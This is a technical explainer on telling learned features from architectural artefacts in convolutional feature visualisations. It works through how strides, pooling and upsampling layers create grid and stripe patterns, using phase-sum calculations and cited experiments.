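# Telling learned features from architectural artefacts in convolutional feature visualisations

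## What feature visualisation is, and why its images contain grids and stripes

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels, step by step, until a chosen part of the network, called the unit, responds strongly. The finished picture is called the optimised input. Researchers also call the method activation maximisation, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) traces it to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. Many optimised inputs contain recognisable things, such as fur, eyes or wheels, and many also contain stripes, dots or chequerboards. Some of these patterns reflect what the network learned during training, while others come from the spacing at which its layers sample the image. The two kinds are hard to tell apart by eye.

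An alternative to optimisation is to search a collection of photographs for the ones that excite the unit most. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on the method, illustrates the drawback with a dog and a tennis ball. If the top photographs all show both, nobody can tell whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or the pair. An optimised input should avoid this problem because the program changes pixels only in ways that raise the response, but some changes raise it quickly for reasons that have little to do with the objects the unit detects.

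### Layers, strides and gradients

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. A convolutional layer slides a filter, or kernel, which is a small table of weights set during training, across that grid. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number underneath and adds up the products, and the total becomes one entry in an output grid. The weights are the same at every position, so the output grid maps where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map, called a channel. The first layer takes colour values as input, and each later layer takes the channels of the layer before it. Most networks replace negative totals with zero between layers.

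The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between one output and the next. A 3×3 filter fits on a 5×5 image in nine places at stride 1 but only four at stride 2, by the formula Dumoulin and Visin (2016) derive in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. They point out that striding is equivalent to computing the output at every position and then discarding most of the results, so it is a form of subsampling. The remaining windows sit on a fixed grid of input positions called the sampling lattice. Strides multiply from layer to layer, and their product is the cumulative stride. After two layers with stride 2, neighbouring outputs lie 4 input pixels apart. Pooling layers also slide a window over the map and usually skip positions, but they output the average or maximum of the window's contents instead of a weighted sum.

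The gradient of a unit's response is a list with one number for each pixel. Each number gives the rate at which the response would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves for training, computes the whole list in one pass from the unit back to the image. Feature visualisation then freezes the weights and moves every pixel a little way along its own entry in the list:

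I ← I + η · ∂f(I)/∂I

Here I is the image, f(I) is the response, and η is the step size. This method, called gradient ascent, takes many steps. Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 for each image, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran 2,560 in *Feature Visualization*, the article that set the standard recipe.

What f measures is up to the researcher. Write h[n, x, y, z] for the value in layer n, at position (x, y), in channel z. The two common choices are:

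- neuron objective: f(I) = h[n, x, y, z], the response at a single position
- channel objective: f(I) = Σ h[n, x, y, z], with the sum running over all x and y

Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their images. Every position counts towards the total in this objective, so an image filled with copies of one motif usually scores higher than an image with a single copy. Some repetition therefore comes from the objective, even when the network learned the motif.

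### What the optimiser produces without constraints

When Olah and colleagues applied the update rule directly to pixels in 2017, they got an image full of noise and meaningless fine patterns, to which the network nevertheless responded strongly. Carefully tuning the step size did not help. After a long run, some of what the unit detects tended to appear, but the fine patterns still dominated. They saw a close relation to adversarial examples, images with small, deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them. The problem persists in newer networks. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also reports that naive optimisation often produces high-frequency adversarial artefacts. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied the method to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, optimising the model's compressed internal version of an image instead of pixels. Every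 channel they tried collapsed into high-frequency noise unless they started from an image that already looked plausible.

Such runs can excite the unit well beyond its normal range. Even with a plausible starting image and several corrective measures, one of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's channels reached a response of 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, with a picture that jumbled eyes, paws and fur. Another reached 11.7, against a normal range of 2.5 to 3.5, and its pictures showed butterfly shapes at one stage of the generation process and noise at others.

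A very high response does not mean a picture is spurious either, so the size of the response cannot distinguish learned patterns from artefacts. The same researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activity into more specific features. One feature reached 10.6, although the highest responses they saw in normal operation were 3 to 4. Its picture showed fine strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the real images that activated it had the same diagonal composition.

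Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the problem to the gradient, which often has large high-frequency components, and to the sensitivity of networks to small high-frequency changes. Most published images therefore come from runs with a regulariser, an added rule that steers the image towards something more natural, for instance by blurring it or shifting it randomly between steps.

### Period, frequency and aliasing

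A high-frequency pattern repeats over a short distance. That distance, in pixels, is the pattern's period, and its spatial frequency is one divided by the period, in cycles per pixel. Pixel columns that alternate between light and dark have period 2 and frequency 0.5, which is the finest regular pattern a pixel grid can hold. A pattern that repeats every 50 pixels has frequency 0.02.

Aliasing occurs when a layer samples a fine pattern too sparsely and the samples trace out a coarser pattern that was never in the image. Take a row of pixels with one bright pixel in every five:

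1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1

A stride of 4 keeps only every fourth pixel. If stripes have a bright pixel (1) every five pixels, starting at pixel 0, and dark pixels (0) between them, the samples at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The pattern has period 5 but looks as if it has period 20. If the bright pixels come every four pixels instead, every sample is 1 and the stripes become an even brightness. If sampling starts one pixel later, every sample is 0. A real filter takes a weighted sum over its window rather than a single pixel, but its output repeats with the stripes, so the same arithmetic applies. Samples 4 pixels apart can faithfully represent only patterns whose period exceeds 8 pixels.

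The best-known early report of the problem is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which found aliasing artefacts in pictures of the second layer of Krizhevsky and colleagues' 2012 network and attributed them to the first layer's stride of 4. When Zeiler and Fergus cut the stride to 2 and shrank the filters from 11×11 to 7×7, the artefacts disappeared and the network classified images better. This is good evidence that the first layer caused the artefacts, but weaker evidence that the stride did, because the filter size changed too. Their pictures also came from a different method, which projects a channel's activity on a real photograph back to pixels. Later work on gradients has made the case that striding causes artefacts much stronger.

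### Four sources of a repeating pattern

A learned feature is a pattern that a unit responds to because of the weights it acquired in training. An architectural artefact is a pattern that arises from the layout of the layers and would appear whatever the network had been trained to detect. A pattern can also fit neither definition, and grids or stripes can enter an optimised input in four ways.

One route is upsampling in the forward pass, the computation that runs from a network's input to its output. Networks that generate images must enlarge small maps into bigger ones, often with a transposed convolution, which spreads each value of the small map over a window of the larger one. Where the windows overlap unevenly, some pixels receive more contributions than their neighbours. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) reports the resulting chequerboards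 in generators with random weights, which shows that the architecture can produce them without any training. An ordinary image classifier has no upsampling layers, so this route matters only when a generator or decoder produces the optimised input, or when the unit sits inside a network that has such layers.

The strides and pooling in classifiers also affect the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The backward pass through a convolution is a transposed convolution, as Odena and colleagues noted, so the same unevenness can reappear in the gradient that the optimiser uses to change each pixel. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) likewise separates chequerboards that arise in the forward pass from those that arise in the backward pass. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) shows that a single stride-2 filter leaves a regular chequerboard in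 the gradient of a blank 16×16 image. In ResNet50, a full-sized network, *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traced much of the gradient's high-frequency power to max pooling. It is less certain how much of the noise in an input optimised without regularisation comes from strides and pooling. Olah and colleagues called them an important part of the explanation, but said they did not fully understand the rest.

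The texture of an optimised input depends partly on the chosen optimiser and regulariser, which can add or remove patterns of their own. The direction of steepest change for an objective depends on how the distance between two images is defined. When Olah and colleagues compared several definitions with the same network and objective, one that accounted for the usual correlation between neighbouring pixels reduced high frequencies, while another increased them. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed regularisers may introduce external biases. In one of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's cases, stronger random shifts and one extra penalty turned a muddy texture into a clean cable. This was an improvement, because the real images that excited the feature also showed cables.

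Finally, the pattern may be there because the unit responds to it. Photographs often show fences, fabrics, keyboards and honeycombs, so a network trained on them is likely to learn to detect such patterns. Zeiler and Fergus found a third-layer channel that responded to mesh patterns, and because their method starts from real photographs, they could show the matching image patches next to it. Optimised inputs don't come with matching patches to check against. Zhu and Cangelosi describe grids, honeycombs and chequerboards in the middle layers of MobileNet, a small classifier, and interpret them as tuning to combinations of edges and textures. They may be right, and their procedure included random shifts, which weaken grids that come from the layers. But MobileNet has strided layers, which can produce chequerboards.

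One pattern can have several of these sources. A unit may respond to vertical lines of any width while the gradient favours one spacing, in which case the orientation of the stripes is learned but their period is not. The network's layout can also affect the learned weights. Odena and colleagues trained image generators against a discriminator, a second network whose gradient is used to improve the generator. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, the generator learned from that gradient to produce images with strong period-2 artefacts; with an ordinary first layer, the artefacts were very mild. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer* argues that a classifier's own filters are affected in the same way, because training updates them with gradients that already contain the chequerboard. For such filters, the question "learned or architectural?" has no single answer, and it is more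 useful to ask whether the unit now responds to the pattern.

### What a wrong reading costs

An analyst who mistakes a grid produced by the layers for a learned feature credits the network with a detector it lacks, and will then wrongly predict how it responds to striped shirts or window blinds. *Learned Features* warns that these pictures can give an illusion of understanding, and a crisp, regular pattern is especially likely to do so. The opposite mistake is to treat all fine texture as an artefact. Olah and colleagues concede that penalties on high frequencies discourage real edges along with the noise. If a unit responds to fine mesh, heavy smoothing may leave a vague, pleasant image without the mesh, and the analyst will miss the detector.

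An invented example shows how hard it can be to tell a learned feature from an architectural artefact. Suppose we optimise an input 224 pixels wide for one channel, using the channel objective, in a network whose first layer has stride 4, like the one Zeiler and Fergus examined. Vertical stripes with a period of 4 pixels fill the resulting image from edge to edge, which makes 224 / 4 = 56 stripes at a spatial frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel.

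The match between period and stride is weaker evidence of an architectural artefact than it first seems. The first layer's windows start every 4 pixels, so any unevenness in how the gradient reaches the pixels must also repeat every 4 pixels. But a unit that had learned to respond to fine vertical lines could easily produce the same picture. With stripes of period 4, every first-layer window away from the image's edges covers the same arrangement of light and dark, so the same response can recur across the whole map, which the channel objective rewards. The direction of the stripes also needs explaining. A stride of 4 normally applies down the image as well as across it, so if the window layout alone is responsible, the gradient must reach the pixels unevenly from column to column and almost evenly from row to row.

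## How upsampling layers put a chequerboard into an image

Uneven treatment of neighbouring pixels is easiest to calculate in a layer that enlarges a feature map, because its windows land directly on the larger grid. A transposed convolution multiplies its whole filter by each input value, places the resulting copies one stride apart, and adds them where they overlap.

### Counting the overlaps

When an upsampling layer applies a filter with three weights and a stride of 2 to a single row of values, the input value x[0] contributes to output pixels 0, 1 and 2, x[1] to pixels 2, 3 and 4, and x[2] to pixels 4, 5 and 6. Pixels 2 and 4 therefore receive two contributions each, while pixel 3 receives one, and this alternation continues along the row. If every input value is 5 and every weight is 1, the output away from the ends runs 10, 5, 10, 5, even though the input is uniform.

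In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply. A 3×3 filter with a stride of 2 in both directions gives a repeating cell of 2×2 pixels, with counts of 4 and 2 in the upper row and 2 and 1 in the lower row. The diagonal neighbours with counts of 4 and 1 differ fourfold, compared with a twofold difference in one dimension.

### The phase-sum rule

Counting contributions ignores the weights, which also matter. In one dimension, the output of a transposed convolution with stride s is

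y[n] = b + Σ x[i] · w[n − s·i], summed over all i

where w holds the filter weights, with zeros beyond the filter's ends, and b is the bias, a constant that the layer adds to every output. Now let every input value equal the same constant c. The weights that reach pixel n are those whose positions leave the same remainder as n after division by s, so

y[n] = b + c · S[n mod s], where S[p] = w[p] + w[p + s] + w[p + 2s] + …

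S[p] is the phase sum for position p in the repeating cell. Nothing else in the formula depends on n, so a constant non-zero input gives a uniform output exactly when all the phase sums are equal. Otherwise, it gives a pattern that repeats every s pixels. With three weights and stride 2, the phase sums are w[0] + w[2] and w[1]. Weights of 1, 1, 1 give sums of 2 and 1, the same as the overlap counts. Weights of 1, 2, 1 give 2 and 2, so this filter produces no grid from a constant input, even though its overlap is uneven.

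The contrast of the grid is proportional to c, which explains why the grid in early generated images was most obvious in strong colours. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* explains that the bias can supply an average colour evenly across the image. The further a colour lies from that average, the more the filters must contribute, and the more visible their unevenness becomes.

A real layer sums many input channels, each with its own filter. If channel k has the constant value A[k], the output at position p in the cell is b + Σ A[k] · S[k, p], summed over k. Grids from different channels can cancel for one set of values and reappear for another, so the safe condition is that the phase sums are equal within every channel. Digital filter designers had published this condition by 1998, but for linear systems, and neural networks are not linear. Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya (2018), in *Super-Resolution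 Using Convolutional Neural Networks Without Any Checkerboard Artifacts*, extended it by following a constant image through the network. Away from the edges, an ordinary convolution turns a constant map into another constant map, and so does replacing negative values with zero. The upsampling layer therefore receives constants, and the calculation above applies.

### Stripes, dots and true chequerboards

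A stride of 2 in both directions gives four phase sums, one for each pixel of the 2×2 cell. Their arrangement determines what an even input turns into:

| Upper row of the cell | Lower row of the cell | Pattern in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 3, 3 | none |
| 4, 2 | 4, 2 | vertical stripes |
| 4, 4 | 2, 2 | horizontal stripes |
| 4, 2 | 2, 2 | a lattice of separate bright dots |
| 4, 2 | 2, 4 | a true chequerboard |

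The literature's name for all of these patterns, chequerboard artefacts, is misleading. The 3×3 filter's overlap counts, with 4 and 2 in one row and 2 and 1 in the next, are the sum of an average of 2.25, vertical stripes of ±0.75, horizontal stripes of ±0.75 and a true chequerboard of only ±0.25. The result looks like bright dots joined by fainter lines.

A true chequerboard is hard to get from a single simple filter. If a two-dimensional filter is the product of a horizontal profile and a vertical one, its phase sums are products too, so it cannot produce the pattern in the last row of the table. It can produce a true chequerboard only if the two sums in each direction cancel, for example 1 and −1, and then it adds nothing to the average brightness. This restriction does not apply to filters without this product form, or to several channels added together.

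Overlap alone cannot produce stripes in only one direction, because a square filter with equal strides has the same overlap counts horizontally and vertically. A layer with stride 4 produces vertical stripes on a uniform input only if its weights make the 16 phase sums in the 4×4 cell vary between columns but not between rows.

### Why even overlap is not enough

An alternating pattern can appear even with the obvious precaution, a filter size that the stride divides exactly. With four weights and stride 2, every pixel away from the ends receives two contributions, but the phase sums, w[0] + w[2] and w[1] + w[3], can still differ. Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 give sums of 0.7 and 0.3, so a constant input of 10 becomes 7, 3, 7, 3 before the bias is added.

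Training could in principle find weights that balance, but Odena and colleagues found that it rarely does so completely. Models with even overlap often still learned filters that produced grids, though milder ones. For the phase sums to be equal, the 16 weights of a 4×4 filter with stride 2 must satisfy three exact equations for every pair of input and output channels. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* argues that an optimisation algorithm cannot be expected to meet such a condition perfectly. In its 2020 experiment, a generator with six transposed convolutions of this size, trained on about 200,000 photographs of faces, produced faces with visible grids. Some of the grid may have come from the discriminator's gradient, because the discriminator also had strided layers.

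### The generator experiments of 2016

Odena and colleagues tested the role of the upsampling layers by building three versions of an image generator. The first used transposed convolution in its last two layers, the second only in its last layer, and the third not at all. Wherever they left out transposed convolution, the generator enlarged the feature map by resizing it and then applied an ordinary convolution.

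After training, the version with two transposed convolutions produced grids with periods of 2 and 4 pixels. The version with one produced only period 2, and the version with none produced no grid. The strides predict these periods. A last layer with stride 2 can produce a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels. The layer before it does the same on a map half the size, and the last layer then doubles the spacing to 4. Successive layers can cancel each other's unevenness, but the researchers found that the unevenness often compounds.

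The same difference was there before training. With random weights, both versions with transposed convolution showed artefacts, and the version without it showed none. The team also saw heavy chequerboards in a different kind of network that repaints photographs in the style of an artwork, and these disappeared after the same change of layer. The evidence is sample images, and the strength of the grids was not measured, so it does not show how much of the original unevenness training removed.

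In *Checkerboard-Artifact-Free Image-Enhancement Network Considering Local and Global Features*, Kinoshita and Kiya (2020) turned the constant-input calculation into a practical test by feeding a uniform grey image to trained networks that correct badly exposed photographs. Two standard designs produced a grid, which also appeared as a lattice of points in the frequency spectrum. A uniform image has no pattern for a network to reproduce, so regular variation in the interior of the output must come from the network itself.

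### Three remedies and their costs

Resizing before convolution, the replacement used in the 2016 experiments, works because it forces the layer's phase sums to be equal. Nearest-neighbour resizing by a factor of 2 copies each value into two adjacent pixels. Resizing this way and then applying a filter with weights a, b, c is equivalent to one transposed convolution with stride 2 and weights a, a + b, b + c, c. Both phase sums are then a + b + c, whatever values the three weights take during training. *Reverse Convolution and Its Applications to Image Restoration* (2025) still describes resizing before convolution as a common remedy.

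The guarantee holds only for constant inputs. A ramp of 0, 1, 2, 3 becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, which climbs in steps 2 pixels wide, and the next filter may not smooth these out. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a review, reports that Durall and colleagues found traces of both transposed convolution and resizing followed by convolution in the frequency spectrum of generated images. These traces were regular enough for a classifier to tell generated images from real ones, so a generator's images may contain a measurable grid even when none is visible.

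Sub-pixel convolution works at the smaller size. For a factor of 2, it computes four small maps with four separate filters, then interleaves them so that each map supplies one position in every 2×2 cell. The overlap is always even, but each position has its own filter and so its own phase sum. Aitken, Ledig and colleagues (2017), in *Checkerboard artifact free sub-pixel convolution*, traced the grids in untrained networks of this type to the independent random values in those filters. They proposed filling one filter at random and copying it to the other three. All four positions then receive the same value at the start of training, so there is no grid.

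Copying the weights adds nothing to the running time, and it seems to help training. In a test on doubling the resolution of photographs, networks that started this way reached a lower error than networks with ordinary random weights or with resizing, at equal computation. But training can make the four filters differ again, and each position in this layer also has its own bias, which Sugawara and colleagues showed must match too. Aitken and colleagues trained only with a pixel-by-pixel error, and left open the problem of grids that arise when the training signal passes through another network with strides or pooling. *An Energy-Efficient Edge Computing Paradigm for Convolution-based Image Upsampling* (2021) also found that the interleaving step uses a lot of memory and adds significant overhead when a device processes one image at a time.

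A more direct remedy is to average the output over one full cell. With stride 2, a two-pixel average turns 10, 5, 10, 5 into a constant 7.5. Sugawara and colleagues placed a fixed layer that does this after the upsampling step, where it removes the grid even if the biases differ. They could add it to a finished network without retraining, but images were better when they trained the network with the layer in place. The layer also removed the stronger grids that appeared when the training signal came from another network instead of pixel error. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer* extends this by applying the average more than once. Two passes with stride 2 give the 1, 2, 1 weighting, which turns the ramp's steps back into a slope.

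Sugawara and colleagues timed all these layers in 2018 on an ordinary processor, with a small network that enlarged images fourfold in each direction:

| Upsampling method | 69×69 input | 180×144 input |
|---|---|---|
| Transposed convolution | 0.009 s | 0.034 s |
| Transposed convolution, then fixed smoothing | 0.012 s | 0.048 s |
| Sub-pixel convolution | 0.016 s | 0.065 s |
| Sub-pixel convolution, then fixed smoothing | 0.024 s | 0.102 s |
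| Resizing, then convolution | 0.107 s | 0.450 s |

Resizing took 12 to 13 times as long as plain transposed convolution because its convolution runs on the enlarged map. The ratio would differ on modern graphics hardware, but resizing would still require more arithmetic. Fixed smoothing is much faster, but its effect on image quality is mixed. When Kinoshita and Kiya added fixed layers to their two standard designs, the output of one came closer to the reference photographs and that of the other moved further away, by about half a decibel on the usual scale of pixel error.

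Smoothing can also hide what a unit responds to. If the smoothing layer comes last, it erases every pattern whose period equals the stride, including any that the unit detects.

### When a generator makes the optimised input

The striped example with period 4 comes from an ordinary classifier, so upsampling in the forward pass cannot have caused its stripes, although the same phase-sum rule also applies in the backward pass. Upsampling in the forward pass could cause such stripes in methods where a generator produces the optimised input.

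Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, introduced the best-known method of this type. They placed a trained image generator G in front of the classifier and froze both networks. The program then adjusted only the code y, the list of numbers that the generator turns into an image, to maximise

f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Here f is the unit's response, and the second term, with λ = 0.005, penalises extreme codes. The gradient runs from the unit back through the image and the generator to the code. The optimiser can therefore reach only images that the generator can produce, and the results looked far more realistic than earlier optimised inputs.

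The generators came from *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), by Dosovitskiy and Brox. The generators' upsampling layers double the size of a map by putting zeros between its values and then convolving, which is equivalent to a transposed convolution with stride 2. Unless the phase sums balance, these layers can add grids with periods of 2, 4, 8 and so on, whichever unit the researcher has chosen.

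A fine mesh of period 2 in an image from this method may come from the generator's last layer, or from a code that the optimiser found because the unit responds to meshes. If the generator's own grid happens to excite the unit, codes with stronger colours will also raise the response by increasing the grid's contrast, and the optimiser might favour them.

The absence of a mesh is no easier to interpret. A generator that cannot produce fine noise keeps the classifier's gradient noise out of the picture, which is the method's main attraction, but it also hides a unit's real response to any pattern the generator cannot produce.

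Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of each picture came from the generator. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of normal photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For the first classifier they cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the pictures. All three used the same generator, which had learned from normal photographs. Units for normal classes produced mostly coherent, sharp images, while units for altered classes produced cut-up objects, false colours or washed-out detail. The generator therefore did not impose its own layout, colour and sharpness on the pictures. The experiment is less informative about grids, because none of the alterations added or removed a regular fine pattern, and a faint grid could have been present in every picture without changing the result.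 A closer test would be to train units on photographs with an added mesh whose period the generator does not tend to produce, and check whether that period appears in the units' pictures.

Other results from the same work show that the generator does influence the images. When the researchers used generators that start from convolutional-layer codes, the images typically filled with highly repeated fragments, whereas codes from a fully connected layer, in which every number depends on the whole image, gave coherent scenes. They suggested that with convolutional codes the optimiser has to tune each small patch separately, without information about the overall layout. Repetition in such an image may reflect the choice of code. Image quality also fell when the classifier's architecture differed from the one the generator had learned to invert, although those classifiers were also deeper, which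 may have contributed.

One way to separate the two contributions is to look for patterns that persist when the unit changes. Szokalski and Modrzejewski did this while preparing starting images for Stable Diffusion. They found that a house-like shape that had seemed meaningful in one channel's image also appeared in the images for unrelated channels that used the same random seed. Similarly, a grid that keeps its period and position across unrelated units would suggest that the generator produced it.

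### Generators in recent visualisation methods

Recent methods mostly use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps. Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimise the compressed image inside such a model and run the decoder only once, at the end, to produce the final image. They left the decoder out of the optimisation partly because including it made each run about ten times slower, and partly because they regard its convolutional blocks as a major source of chequerboards in the gradient. Their optimiser therefore cannot exploit unevenness in the decoder, but the decoder could still add a grid to the final image. They judged their images by eye, which can miss a weak regular pattern.

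*DEXTER* (2025) gives the optimiser even less control over fine detail. It searches for a text prompt that makes an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion produce images that excite the chosen unit. A prompt can describe a chain-link fence, but it can't reliably specify stripes exactly 4 pixels apart, so the precise spacing of any fine pattern reflects the image model more than the unit.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* avoids prompts by adding the gradient of the unit's response at each denoising step. On 100 features of DINOv3, a current vision model, human raters gave its images an average of 2.92 out of 4 for how clearly they conveyed a shared concept. Images from a 2023 method that optimises without a generator scored 1.92 and often contained high-frequency artefacts. This is good evidence that a diffusion model makes the pictures easier to interpret. However,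 the ratings and the automatic image-quality scores do not measure regular grids separately, so they do not show whether faint ones remain. According to the paper, a preference for natural images may also hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. A fine grid that a unit has learned to detect could be one of them.

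## How striding and pooling put a grid into the gradient

In the forward pass, an image classifier shrinks its input from a large grid of pixels to a small map of outputs, and no layer enlarges a map. The gradient travels the other way, so every strided layer has to spread it over a larger map.

### The backward pass of a strided layer

In one dimension, a convolutional layer with stride s computes

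z[i] = b + Σ w[m] · x[s·i + m], summed over all m

where x is the row of pixels, w the filter and b the bias. Suppose backpropagation has already worked out g[i], the rate at which the unit's response f rises with the output z[i]. Pixel n enters output i through the weight w[n − s·i], if the filter reaches that far, so the chain rule gives

∂f/∂x[n] = Σ g[i] · w[n − s·i], summed over all i

This is the formula for a transposed convolution, with g in place of the small map. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer* gives the same identity for two-dimensional layers with many channels. When every g[i] equals c, the gradient at pixel n is c times the phase sum for that pixel's place in the repeating cell, so the gradient repeats every s pixels unless the phase sums are all equal.

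The bias does not depend on the pixels, so it drops out of the gradient. The whole gradient therefore passes through the filter, without the even component that a generator's bias can add.

A uniform g occurs in practice when the channel objective sums a first-layer channel's outputs before the network replaces negative totals with zero. Then g[i] is 1 everywhere, whatever the image contains. If the outputs are read after that step, g[i] is 1 where the total was positive and 0 elsewhere. For deeper units, g varies across the map with the image. Because the formula is linear in g, the average of g still produces the phase-sum grid, and the variation around that average adds other patterns.

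In a minimal example, *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) applies a 2×2 filter with stride 2 to a 16×16 image of ones. The filter's upper row is 1, 1 and its lower row is 1, −1. Each pixel lies in exactly one of the 64 windows. The gradient of the summed output is 1 at 192 pixels and −1 at the other 64, one at the lower right of each window. Since the windows cover every pixel equally, the grid comes from the weights alone.

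### Counting contributions in real layers

The number of windows that reach a pixel depends only on the filter's size and its stride:

| Filter and stride | Contributions along one axis | Contributions in two dimensions | Period in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2, stride 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 11×11, stride 4 | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 9, 6 or 4 | 4 |
| 7×7, stride 2 | 4, 3 | 16, 12 or 9 | 2 |
| 1×1, stride 2 | 1, 0 | 1 or 0 | 2 |
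| 4×4, stride 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 16×16, stride 16 | 1 at all 16 positions | 1 | 16 |

The first layer of Krizhevsky and colleagues' 2012 network uses 11×11 filters with stride 4. If the weights along one axis are numbered from 0 to 10, weights 0, 4 and 8 reach the first position in the 4×4 cell, 1, 5 and 9 reach the second, 2, 6 and 10 reach the third, and only 3 and 7 reach the fourth. Nine of the cell's pixels therefore receive 9 contributions each, six receive 6 and one receives 4, which accounts for all 121 weights in the filter. If all the weights were equal, the gradient would consist of strong 3×3 blocks separated by weaker horizontal and vertical lines one pixel wide.

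Zeiler and Fergus replaced this layer with 7×7 filters at stride 2, which ResNets also use. The ratio between the largest and smallest counts falls from 9:4 (2.25) to 16:9 (about 1.8), and the period halves from 4 to 2. The counts are more even, but the gradient can still contain a grid, which is harder to see at the shorter period. Zeiler and Fergus's clean pictures therefore do not guarantee an even gradient.

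Equal weights would produce a mesh, but other weights can produce vertical stripes alone, as in the striped example. Suppose an invented 11×11 filter detects broad vertical edges. Its horizontal profile is five weights of −1, then 0, then five weights of 1. Its vertical profile is 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, and each weight in the filter is the product of the two. The phase sums are −1, 0, 1, 0 across and 8, 8, 8, 8 down, so with g equal to 1, every row of the gradient repeats −8, 0, 8, 0. The result is stripes that are vertical because of the filter's weights and have a period of 4 because of the stride, even though the filter responds best to an edge much wider than 4 pixels.

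A filter tuned to stripes 4 pixels apart, with a horizontal profile that repeats 1, 0, −1, 0, produces gradient rows that run 24, 0, −24, 0. The stripes are three times as strong as before and sit in a different position within the cell, but their direction and period are the same. We can therefore trace the stripes entirely to the backward pass and still not know which kind of filter the network has.

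### Filters that skip pixels

A 1×1 filter with stride 2 is the extreme case, because it uses only one input position in four, and the other three receive no gradient through it. In a ResNet, such filters are usually on shortcuts deeper in the network, and the skipped positions may still receive some gradient through larger filters on the main path.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) illustrated the problem in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, using a ResNet34 with random weights. They recorded a hidden layer's response to a real image, then ran unregularised gradient descent on the pixels of a second image to reproduce it. They repeated this with a version of the network that shrinks its maps by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. The standard network's reconstruction contained noise, which they attribute to the positions that striding skips.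 The demonstration uses a single image, but the network was untrained, so the noise cannot be a learned feature.

The same work also suggests that optimised images can contain patterns specific to strided networks. The researchers reconstructed 500 photographs of wild animals from the first stage of a trained ResNet50, then compared a second network's activity on each original and its reconstruction. When the second network was a ResNet34, which also has strided convolutions, unregularised pixel optimisation scored 0.974 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and reconstructions from an image generator scored 0.954. With VGG19, which shrinks its maps by max pooling, the generator scored higher, at 0.801 against 0.722 for pixel optimisation. The reason may be that the optimised images contained fine patterns that both ResNets sample in the same way. But the two ResNets share more than their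 strides, so the result is only suggestive.

### Patch layers

Many newer networks begin with windows that neither overlap nor leave gaps. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, starts with 4×4 filters at stride 4. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 cuts the image into 16×16-pixel patches and applies the same weights to each, which is equivalent to using 16×16 filters at stride 16.

Each pixel receives one contribution per filter, so the overlap is even. But each phase sum is now a single weight, so the sums are equal only if all the filter's weights are the same. Such a filter could measure only the average colour of the patch. Any filter that detects a pattern therefore puts a copy of itself, scaled by g, into the gradient of every patch. A 224-pixel image fits 56 copies across in ConvNeXt and 14 in ViT-B/16. The gradient adds up the copies from all the first layer's filters, so each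 patch shows a mixture that can differ from patch to patch, but the boundaries between patches stay in the same places.

ConvNeXt could produce the striped example without uneven overlap. Its first layer has the right stride, and the mixture of filters would only need to vary more from column to column than from row to row.

### How repeated steps build up the grid

The grid in one gradient may be faint, but later steps tend to reinforce it. In the earlier example of the 2×2 filter on the image of ones, each step with a step size of 0.05 raises three pixels in every cell by 0.05 and lowers the fourth by 0.05. After ten steps, each cell contains 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5. This grid is the only change to the image, and it has doubled each window's output from 2 to 4.

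The same applies to other filters. Adding the phase-sum pattern to the image raises every complete window's total in proportion to the sum of the squared phase sums, which cannot be negative. As the pattern grows, it can turn negative totals positive, so more windows pass a gradient back and g becomes more uniform.

The grid also stays in one place, because the windows start at the same pixels in every step. Its contributions therefore add up in full, while parts of the gradient that change from step to step partly cancel. Over the 2,560 steps of the standard recipe, a fixed contribution grows 2,560-fold, but one that varies independently at each step grows only about 51-fold, the square root of 2,560. Real gradients fall between these extremes, and growth eventually stops, for instance when pixels reach the brightness limits. In 2016, Odena and colleagues saw severe artefacts in images from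 DeepDream, an early feature visualisation program, when they kept the network at a fixed position.

Deeper strided layers add longer periods. In a stack of layers that each have three weights of 1 and a stride of 2, a uniform gradient at the top becomes 2, 1, 2, 1 after passing back through one layer and 3, 2, 3, 1 after two, which repeats every 4 pixels. A third layer gives 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4, 1, which has period 8. In general, the possible periods are the cumulative strides. If three layers with stride 2 follow a first layer with stride 4, an optimised input could contain periods of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. The filters of the earlier layers can weaken or strengthen the longer periods.

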